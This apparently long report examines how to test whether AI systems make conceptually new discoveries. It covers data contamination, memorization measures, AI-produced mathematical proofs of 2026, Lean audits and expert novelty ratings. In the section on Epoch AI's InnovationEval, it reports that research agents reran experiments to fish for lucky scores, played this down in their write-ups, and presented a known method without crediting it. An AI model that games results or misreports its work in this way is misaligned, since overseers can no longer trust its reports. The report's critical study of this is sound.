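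Talkie and Hla's models are also limited by language, because they learned almost entirely from English. Planck and Einstein published in German, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita set out the calculus that Einstein needed for general relativity in a paper in French. An English-only model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore lack much of the work available to Einstein.

Scaling up will help, but the supply of historical text limits how much. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The models that proved famous theorems in autumn 2026 are far stronger. The models with the cleanest training data will remain too weak for the hardest tests unless somebody finds a way to train a strong model on much less text, or to generate more text without letting modern knowledge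 in.

### How contamination gets in

Even a small risk of contamination can make a small model's success weak evidence, though without that risk it would be much stronger evidence than a failure. The same model finds relativity 1% of the time if language models can make such discoveries at all. With an added 5% chance that the answer leaked into its training data and the model repeats it, the chance of a success is about 6% if language models can make the discovery and 5% if they can't. A success would therefore shift the odds by a factor of only 1.2. For a success to be strong evidence, the risk of contamination must be well below the chance that the model makes the discovery itself.

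Current filters are far less reliable than that. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to detect phrases that did not belong in 1930 and used it to remove suspect documents. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie nevertheless named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

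Some of the leaks come from wrong dates in library catalogues, and others from new introductions and footnotes in reprints of old books. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that its filter could also let through later volumes of a periodical that started before 1913. Scientific journals are periodicals, so this leak could affect the text that matters most for a physics test. The paper also warns that a model may pick up values from after the cutoff, which are harder to detect than facts.

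Contamination can also enter after the main training. To turn Talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its replies, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably shapes its behaviour. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. It is hard to know whether the model could also pick up a modern way of framing scientific problems.

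### Measuring contamination

The simplest check is to question the model about later events, but it can answer correctly without having read about them. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured how often this can happen in economic forecasting, rather than scientific discovery. For 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they gave language models only the date and asked whether the US economy grew by more or less than 2% a year in that quarter. They compared modern models with models trained only on text from before a fixed date.

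The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen strong quarter a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards.

Suppose, for example, that 8 of the 10 quarters in an early period were strong, but only 4 of the 10 in a later period. A model gives every early quarter the same high score and every late quarter the same low one, perhaps because of an accidental association with the year. Pairing each of the 12 strong quarters with each of the 8 weak ones gives 96 pairs. The model ranks 48 pairs correctly and 8 wrongly, and the other 40 are ties, which count half. Its AUC is (48 + 20)/96, or about 0.71, although its scores don't separate strong quarters from weak ones within either period.

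Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare each modern model, on the same questions, with control models whose training data can't contain the answers. Six of the seven modern models beat the main control by more than chance would explain. None of them clearly beat a small model whose training also covered the whole period, so the study doesn't show whether large models memorize more than small ones. A second set of questions, on whether the central bank raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, was useless for detecting memorization because one of the controls scored 0.79 on it. The researchers don't know why it scored that high.

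Rediscovery tests need the same kind of control. If a model trained on text up to 1930 correctly answers a question about the 1950s, an evaluator should check how often a similar model trained on text up to 1900 does. A large difference would suggest either a leak or useful knowledge from the years between 1900 and 1930. Evaluators don't need a control to tell that Talkie's information about the United Nations leaked, because nobody in 1930 could have guessed the name and the details. Leaks of scientific ideas are harder to identify, because the test uses ideas that somebody could have worked out from earlier knowledge.

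Another approach is to test whether the model has seen a particular text. One popular score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. If the model has memorised the text, even these tokens should be fairly probable. But a text can also be predictable because its style is familiar. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the scores sorted documents by period and type instead of by whether the model had seen them. That would be a serious flaw in a rediscovery test, where the texts being checked all date from after the cutoff.

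The training data of one model, OLMo-2, are open to search, so this could be checked. Exact-match searches showed that the central-bank documents in the data stopped on 2 November 2022, a year before the developers' stated cutoff. Among documents of the same type and year, the Min-K% scores did not distinguish those that were in the data from those that were not.

Searching the training data is the most reliable of these checks, but it finds only the wording that the evaluator searches for, so it would miss a paraphrase of relativity in a science-fiction story. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models at all. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to refute a claim that such a model has produced new science, because nobody outside the company can show that the idea was in the data. The paper also objects to reports that omit failed attempts and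 the full record of what people told the model. Those omissions matter for Hla's experiment too, where one striking answer came among many poor ones.

### Disguised discoveries and simulated worlds

Evaluators would rather test existing strong models, but they can't withhold later knowledge simply by telling a model to behave as if it were 1905. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) cites tests in which such instructions did not reliably suppress later knowledge that was causally related to the question. For example, a model may avoid the word "relativity" but still use later knowledge to choose which assumption to drop.

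In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguise landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the specialist vocabulary, then test whether a model can reconstruct the technical solution. This prevents the model from matching a famous name to a famous answer, but the answer is still in its weights, and it can recognise a puzzle by its structure. For example, a physics student would think of Einstein on reading about somebody in a sealed box who can't tell whether a force comes from the floor speeding up or from a large mass below. The puzzle's writer also chooses which facts to include, so the model starts with the kind of human guidance that worries the designers of the Einstein Test.

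Disguising a problem is more useful when the model is also tested on the undisguised version. The audit of future memory gives agents pairs of financial tasks with the same dates and figures, one with the company's real identity and one without it. If the agent does much better with the real name, memory is probably helping. An evaluator could give a model the same scientific problem in its historical form and in disguise, though equal scores might only mean that the model recognized the problem in both forms.

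Using a simulated world avoids the problem of text. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravitation. According to Zhang, the model learned something, but it arrived at a different law for each planetary system, and all of them were wrong. A model can thus make good predictions using separate local rules, without the single abstraction that covers every case. This failure is more informative than Hla's, because the data fit one simple law and the researchers could see what the model had formed in its place. The result still concerns a specialised model, not the systems that write proofs.

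### Epoch AI's test with a recent discovery

The remaining option is to choose a discovery too recent to be in a strong model's training data. The research group Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with a test called InnovationEval. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training language models published in January (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

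*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a method for training models on code and mathematics. Training usually gives a model one number per attempt, such as 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. That number doesn't identify which of several hundred tokens caused a failure, but the computer often returns an error message too. SDPO shows the model its own attempt and the message, and records which tokens the model then considers more or less likely. It then trains the model to make those choices without the message. The model thus acts as its own teacher and gets a signal for every token instead of one for the whole attempt.

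Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (3,000 hours on one graphics processor, or the equivalent on several) and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. They were scored on the share of SDPO's improvement that their own method achieved, so they did not have to reproduce SDPO itself. Later runs used newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and one run gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

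| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorised | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorised | Tried SDPO, then dropped it after poor results |
| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Below SDPO |

Sol's figure was 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

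An overseer who had only the agents' write-ups would have overestimated both how well the methods worked and how new they were. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Astra had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", yet it presented its method without naming SDPO as the source.

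In the last three rows of the table, models that knew the answer still couldn't match the original result, so part of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea. An agent in the first two rows might therefore have thought of something as good as SDPO, implemented it badly and abandoned it. Owen and Bye's scores don't distinguish that agent from one that had no good ideas. A judge could distinguish them by also reading each agent's discarded proposals, or by having the same skilled engineers implement every proposal.

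A high score would also have been ambiguous, because an agent could match SDPO by recombining existing ideas. Researchers had long trained one model to imitate another and used error messages to help models correct their work, and SDPO combines these ideas in a new way. InnovationEval measures whether agents can produce a useful advance without having read it, which matters a great deal for automating research, but it doesn't specifically test conceptual invention. It also covers only one discovery so far, though Epoch AI plans to repeat the method with others.

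Other recent tests of AI research agents have found similar limits, but they don't withhold a known discovery. In an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, agents without internet access produced no fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled published ones. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November 2026 benchmark of 25 open-ended machine-learning problems. Agents had 12 hours and powerful processors to design their own experiments, and all five models fell below the target.

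Epoch AI's design goes out of date quickly. SDPO was a valid target for models trained before January 2026, but newer models had apparently memorised it by the autumn. Comparing the old and new models still gives a rough idea of how much knowing the paper helps, although the newer models are also more capable in general. Tests based on unpublished work would stay valid for longer. The Einstein Test paper cites a microbiology case in which an AI system, given only introductory information, proposed a hypothesis that matched findings the researchers had not yet published. Scientists could agree to hold back a few finished results for this purpose, but they would have to check their earlier papers for hints, and other groups might publish the same discovery first.

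## What the AI proofs of 2026 contain that is new

A system can't recall the solution to an open problem, because nobody has found one yet, though it may have read every ingredient of the solution. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026, so researchers can search the solutions for abstractions that weren't in the literature. This evidence is observational, because nobody ran a control, and AI companies chose most of the problems and decided what to publish. The four results below differ in how much new thinking they seem to contain and in how much of the proof any expert has been able to read.

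### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we place n points in the plane. His best arrangement was a square grid. A step between two grid points has length √m if it goes a across and b up, where a and b are integers with a² + b² = m. From any point there are 8 such steps if m = 5, 16 if m = 5 × 13 = 65, and 32 if m = 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105. If we shrink the grid until these steps are one unit long, every point far enough from the edge has that many neighbours at unit distance.

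Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of steps. But it also makes m larger, so the grid has to grow to fit the steps, and the number of unit distances grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent c above 1, such as 1.01, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^c unit distances.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by a commentary from each of its nine authors.

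The grid points can be read as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with the whole numbers of larger number systems, called number fields. The degree of a number field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for the grid. In a suitable field of high degree, a single prime such as 101 splits into many factors, and each factor multiplies the number of available steps, as a separate prime did on the grid. So the model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow. The resulting points lie in a space of many dimensions, and taking one complex coordinate of each puts them in the plane. The number of unit distances then exceeds n^(1+ε) for a fixed ε. In one worked example ε is about 6 × 10^−38, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

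Nearly all the ingredients were already in the literature. The construction only works if certain quantities don't grow too fast with the degree of the number field, and in the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had built towers of number fields in which they grow slowly enough. Other mathematicians had already used such towers to make error-correcting codes and sphere packings. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient. In their version, the new material is two lemmas, neither of which needs a new kind of mathematical object.

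Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why number theorists would have passed over this step. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one number field and use more and more of its numbers. Every field gives essentially the same count as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general type. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. So at least one person had already had the central idea, and the model's advantage was that it followed the idea through.

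Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one. Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. Its written reasoning covers a vast range of constructions before reaching the crucial one, and Shankar concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. These views are compatible, because a group of experts can also have original ideas after being told what to look for.

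Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how much new thinking a proof requires. Suppose that k bits of hints would allow an expert to reconstruct the proof in time t. The proof's difficulty is then roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. With 3 bits there are only 8 sequences to try, but with 30 there are about a billion. Unlike K(x | C), this measure counts the time needed to find a proof. The hints here might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid to other number systems, and to let the degree grow while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. His hunch is that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of distinct distances, would need a longer one, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He calls this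 wild speculation, and the measure still needs work. For example, the hint to look for a counterexample is one bit long but was worth far more than that to people who were sure the conjecture was true.

The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. Sawin simplified the argument so that it needs only one prime instead of many. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) followed the same month. Sawin also tried to extend the method to distinct distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both cases. This is evidence against the idea applying widely, at least to the problems closest to it.

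### Zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. No one had proved this, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's AI raised this bound to 67.2%. The paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), lists the AI as its author.

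The proof builds on a 1973 argument by Hugh Montgomery, who assumed the Riemann hypothesis. A zero can be repeated, as x² has a double zero at 0, and Montgomery wanted to know how many zeros are simple, meaning that they occur once. Let N be the number of zeros up to some height, counting a zero of multiplicity m as m zeros. The quantity 2m − m² is 1 for a simple zero, 0 for a double zero and negative for anything higher. Adding it up over the distinct zeros gives

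number of simple zeros ≥ 2N − (sum of m²).

Montgomery showed that the sum of m² is at most about 4N/3, so at least 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3 of the zeros are simple.

Montgomery got the figure of 4N/3 by evaluating a sum over all pairs of zeros. Pairs that coincide contribute exactly the sum of m². If every zero is on the critical line, the other pairs contribute nothing negative, so the total is an upper bound on the sum of m². Zeros off the line can contribute negative amounts, and then the total is no longer an upper bound. More recently, mathematicians including Siegfred Baluyot and Daniel Goldston showed that Montgomery's total holds without the Riemann hypothesis, but they could handle the negative terms only by assuming that all the zeros are very close to the line.

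Claude's proof represents all the zeros together in one large matrix, a square array of numbers, and doesn't require each term to be nonnegative. Each distinct zero on the line adds one positive direction to the matrix, and each pair of zeros off the line adds one positive and one negative direction. An inequality from linear algebra then relates the number of positive directions to two totals that Montgomery's method already supplies. The result is again 2N/3, but now for zeros that are both simple and on the line, with no unproved assumption. Adjusting the construction raises the proportion to 67.25%.

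The matrix is a finite piece of a mathematical form studied by André Weil, and Enrico Bombieri showed in 2000 that its negative directions count zeros off the line. The paper describes its new ingredient as "a linear-algebraic reading" of an existing sum. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist quoted in Howlett's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, said the problem had needed "a new real idea", and this result seems to provide one.

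Anthropic reports that the idea originated when Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly encouragement, told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are separate instances of the model with their own assignments.

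Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of the subagent behind an early version of the result. The coordinating instance of Claude had asked it to develop an idea for bounding the number of zeros off the line. The subagent found that this didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way that its instructions hadn't suggested. This is good evidence that no person supplied the step. It's harder to tell how the subagent arrived at it, because the transcript omits its private reasoning.

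Other people took up the idea within weeks. Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, found Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism hard to see. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) replaces the whole matrix construction with a single inequality about functions. It shows that a bound of Montgomery's form, 2N minus a sum over pairs, holds even when some pairs contribute negative amounts. It also proves two results that Claude's paper lacks, including a lower bound on the share of zeros that are simple, on the line, or both. In an interview with Live Science, Lamzouri compared Claude to heavy machinery that extracts a treasure from an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there.

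*More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) and *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) improved the bounds further in October.

| Share of zeros | Before August | Claude's paper | October papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and on the line | 40.7% | 67.25% | 67.35% |
| Distinct | 70% | 83.62% | 83.9% |
| Simple, on the line, or both | no separate record | not stated | 88.9% |

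Claude's paper gives the earlier record for distinct zeros as 66.03%, but Lamzouri cites a proof by Haseo Ki and Yoonbok Lee that more than 70% are distinct. Claude searched 54 papers to check that its result was new and seems to have missed this proof, though the result was still new.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since superseded the headline number. All the nontrivial zeros are on the critical line, and H. M. Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had already shown that, if the hypothesis is true, at least 19/27 of them, or 70.4%, are simple. The method may remain useful, since people could try it on related functions whose zeros are less well understood.

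### The 3-SAT algorithm

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the new running time as

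2^(O(n/√log n))

when the number of conditions is proportional to n. The exponent still grows, but more slowly than n.

Anthropic's algorithm is recursive, meaning it builds its method for a large problem from its method for a smaller one. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes in the network the algorithm works on and reduces part of the exponent by a constant factor. If we ignore smaller terms, a saving of √log n corresponds to a factor of √2 per level. Ten levels take the network from two nodes to 2^1024 but reduce the exponent by only a factor of 32. The saving therefore outweighs the overhead only on enormous inputs. By the paper's calculation, algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

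Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's preprint is dated 17 October. If the two systems worked independently, the idea was probably within reach of any system of that strength with the same literature. Even so, it could be more than a recombination of existing ideas, as calculus was when Newton and Leibniz each developed it.

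Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that simpler proofs appeared within days. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted one that they called elementary, titled *Counting from geographic information retrieval*. The title suggests that a key part of the proof came from research on searching data by location. If so, part of what complexity theorists needed may have been available in another field.

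The follow-up papers use the result in two ways. Carmen Strassle proves that any fast enough algorithm for a problem related to 3-SAT would speed up the simulation of a large class of theoretical computers. That theorem depends on the algorithm existing, but not on how it works. *Lowered crossover points* instead reuses the algorithm's recursion to count, for every j, the choices that satisfy exactly j conditions. Only this second kind of reuse is evidence that the algorithm contains a transferable idea. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) also extends the work to counting solutions.

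The refutation also removed the basis for hundreds of published results about the difficulty of other problems, which had assumed the hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990. They prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to a weaker version of the refuted one, which rules out algorithms running in time 2^(n^0.99), for example. They also prove that the usual way of deriving difficulty results still works with the Satisfiability Hypothesis. So the field is reorganising with the help of a concept that humans introduced decades ago.

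The 3-SAT evidence is more ambiguous than the evidence on the zeta function. A proof that experts can simplify within days may contain a new idea that turned out to be easy to state, or an old one that everybody had overlooked. To tell which, somebody would have to trace the recursion's origins, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the four proofs is the hardest to assess. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and, according to IANS (2026), an archive of nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument. The archive also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

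Most of what is known about the proof's origin comes from Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. He started in an easier setting, then steered the search towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the work, which took less than six weeks. People therefore contributed more to this proof than to the zeta bound, where Sumner left the mathematics to Claude. Alpöge's account describes a combination of two ideas, but it leaves open whether combining them required a third, new idea.

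The archive's length is a poor guide to how many concepts it contains. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted he had deliberately let the proof grow long and that most of it is probably unnecessary. A version with 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that it also passes the checks. Some of the reduction may come from more compact code rather than a simpler argument, but most of the definitions and lemmas in the original archive can't have been essential.

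It's too early to say whether AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept. Mathematicians have begun to explain the proof to one another. The number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge on 1 December (*Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Plus Maths). Three days later, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) described mathematicians as still trying to make sense of it.

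A second manuscript on the same hypothesis came out within hours. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released the 940-page draft early because of Alpöge's announcement. The draft aims to prove a broader version of the hypothesis than the one Claude and Alpöge proved.

The draft's argument is easier to describe than the AI proof's, because Masullo wrote it for people to read. According to the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, Masullo starts from John Tate's 1950 reformulation of the zeta function and a formula of Weil's that equates a sum over primes with a sum over zeros. Alain Connes had obtained part of this in 1998, but only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo extends it to all primes, then measures the distance between functions so coarsely that zeros outside a strip around the critical line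 stop contributing. The strip can be arbitrarily narrow, which would leave only zeros on the line. Masullo describes the Riemann hypothesis as a topological phenomenon.

That certainly looks like an attempt at a new way of seeing the problem, but nobody has established that it works. Dawan News reports that people using AI found errors within eight hours. Vakil said these problems must be resolved before anyone can accept the proof. Brian Conrad, the Stanford number theorist who had been reviewing the draft for months, described it as "undergoing major revision", according to a 23 November post on the blog Number 10. New concepts and correct results are separate achievements. Unlike the human draft, the AI archive contains a finished proof, but few people have been able to extract its viewpoint.

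### Has AI built new theory?

*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, said that AI systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques they absorbed from the existing literature". It gave one exception, the solution to another of Erdős's problems, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. People who had worked on the problem began by translating it into the language of probability. ChatGPT solved it in its original form, but Terence Tao observed that the solution still implies a link between whole numbers and probability.

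*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay published in August 2026 on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, made the stronger claim that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" in order to solve a problem. It sorted AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and novel applications of known techniques. It also predicted that an AI would develop such a framework, probably soon.

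Counterexamples look less central in the autumn's results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released in a batch on 6 October.

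In May, Gowers explained that he found a counterexample less worrying than a proof because he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have seemed to need a major new idea. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected, and this autumn it did.

But the count doesn't show whether the proofs contain new concepts. Somebody can prove a general theorem by combining two published results, and a counterexample may depend on a concept nobody had before. djbinder's figures are evidence against the claim that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, but everything else on the list could still fall into the essay's other category, novel applications of known techniques.

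Experts who looked at the October batch found both reuse and originality, sometimes in the same proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as they could be. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentioned the papers' "clever new ideas", but he was describing what mathematicians could do once they understood them. Quanta Magazine reported on 19 October that experts had unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Large implications can follow from an old method, so this too is only indirect evidence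 of a new concept.

None of these later comments describes an AI-built theory in the essay's sense. However, the way companies use these systems does little to encourage theory-building. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, notes that the best autonomous results have come from working through lists of problems, whereas many mathematicians spend years developing a research programme. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to obtain its 372 results. Giving a system credit for each solved problem does not reward time spent on definitions that might help someone else later. The absence of a theory is therefore weak evidence that the systems can't produce one.

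The disagreement is partly about scale. The zeta result includes a step that wasn't in the literature and that helped other people prove further results, so it meets this report's definition of conceptual invention if we count a single inequality as an abstraction. It falls far short of a framework, meaning a body of connected definitions that people use to ask new questions. The unit distance proof is closer to recombination, because it is mostly new in how it sets up known objects. The published evidence doesn't yet favour either description for the 3-SAT algorithm or the Riemann proof.

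OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. For the other 362, outsiders can compare the finished proof with the literature, but they would need better records to see which ideas the system tried or what people had suggested to it.

### Auditing a formal proof for new concepts

A Lean proof records every definition and lemma it uses, so researchers could look for new concepts without first understanding the whole argument.

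1. Take the shortest checked version of the proof and list the definitions that the main theorem depends on and that are absent from Mathlib.
2. Remove definitions that mathematicians already have. Mathlib covers only part of known mathematics, so many of the definitions on the list will be old ones that nobody had written in Lean. The comparison has to be by meaning, because a system may give a known concept a new name.
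3. Count how many separate results in the proof use each remaining definition, and discard those that do no work.
4. Take out one definition at a time, together with the lemmas about it, and have an automatic prover repair the proof. Record how much longer the proof becomes and how much computation the repair needs.
5. Follow the surviving definitions through later papers and libraries to see whether other people use them on other problems.

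Suppose a definition and its basic lemmas take up 60 lines of the 76,000-line Riemann proof, and the proof uses them in 120 places. If each use takes 1 line, and would take 15 without the definition, the saving is 120 × 14 − 60 = 1,620 lines, or about 2% of the proof. That would be substantial for one definition. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what is typical, so the auditors would also need to run the procedure on human proofs, most of which don't introduce a lasting concept either.

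Which version of the proof they started from would make a large difference. In the 17-million-line archive, a definition could be used thousands of times in passages that the 76,000-line version omits. According to Number 10, critics also found vacuous definitions in the archive, ones that impose no real condition. An auditor who only counted new names would have credited the system with inventing these.

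The fourth step can also give the wrong answer, as the zeta proofs show. If auditors removed the matrix from Claude's proof and a prover could only expand its definition, the proof would become much longer and the matrix would look essential, yet Lamzouri found a simpler proof without it. The added length depends on the methods the prover tried, so it doesn't show that the theorem needs the matrix. A better test is to compare several independent proofs of the same theorem and look for what they share. Lamzouri's and Claude's proofs both bound the zeros without controlling the sign of every term, and this technique is a more plausible candidate for the new idea than the matrix.

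Some new ideas don't appear as definitions. The crucial step in the unit distance proof was letting the degree grow while keeping the primes fixed. In Lean this would be a choice of how to apply existing definitions, so the first step of the audit would miss it. Auditors would also have to list new lemmas and check whether any applies known objects in a way that is new to the literature.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for any of the four results. The Lean repository for the zeta bound documents an audit, but it checks that the theorems have no hidden assumptions and rely only on Lean's standard axioms. Most of the tools exist. Software can trace which results depend on which, and Gangloff's study of Mathlib has already used how definitions are later used to predict which ones people single out. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results come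 with complete Lean proofs, so there is also plenty of material. The last step is the slowest. Lamzouri took about a month to rework a short paper that he could read, and people can't start using the ideas in the Riemann proof until somebody has worked out what they are.

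## Expert ratings and text-based novelty scores

Tracing the ideas in a proof can take experts weeks. Two quicker methods are to ask experts how novel a piece of work seems and to have a computer compare its wording with earlier text.

### Ratings before and after the work is done

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed up their earlier finding that experts rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. The ideas concerned language models, and the AI ones came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper, spending an average of 103 hours. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came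 from. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same ideas at both stages.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their early advantage. It's less clear that the human ideas ended up better, because none of the final differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

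The fall in novelty is the most relevant result here because the proposed methods hadn't changed. The later reviewers were different people, but that can't fully explain the fall, since the novelty score for human ideas barely changed. The AI proposals probably seemed more novel than the finished papers showed them to be. Ratings of the proposals also correlated only weakly with ratings of the papers on most measures.

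### Looking for the source

Reviewers may also call an idea novel because they don't know the earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Most of the documents were new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' code. The rest were published examples, including four from Si's team.

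The experts found that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) closely matched earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the matches (24% of all the documents). In seven of the 12, the whole method corresponded to one or two existing papers. The other five took a significant part of their method from two or three papers.

One of the four examples from Si's team was a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty using a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had already described the method, but called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix, a standard term for a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match. The experts who rated the proposal in the original study had missed it.

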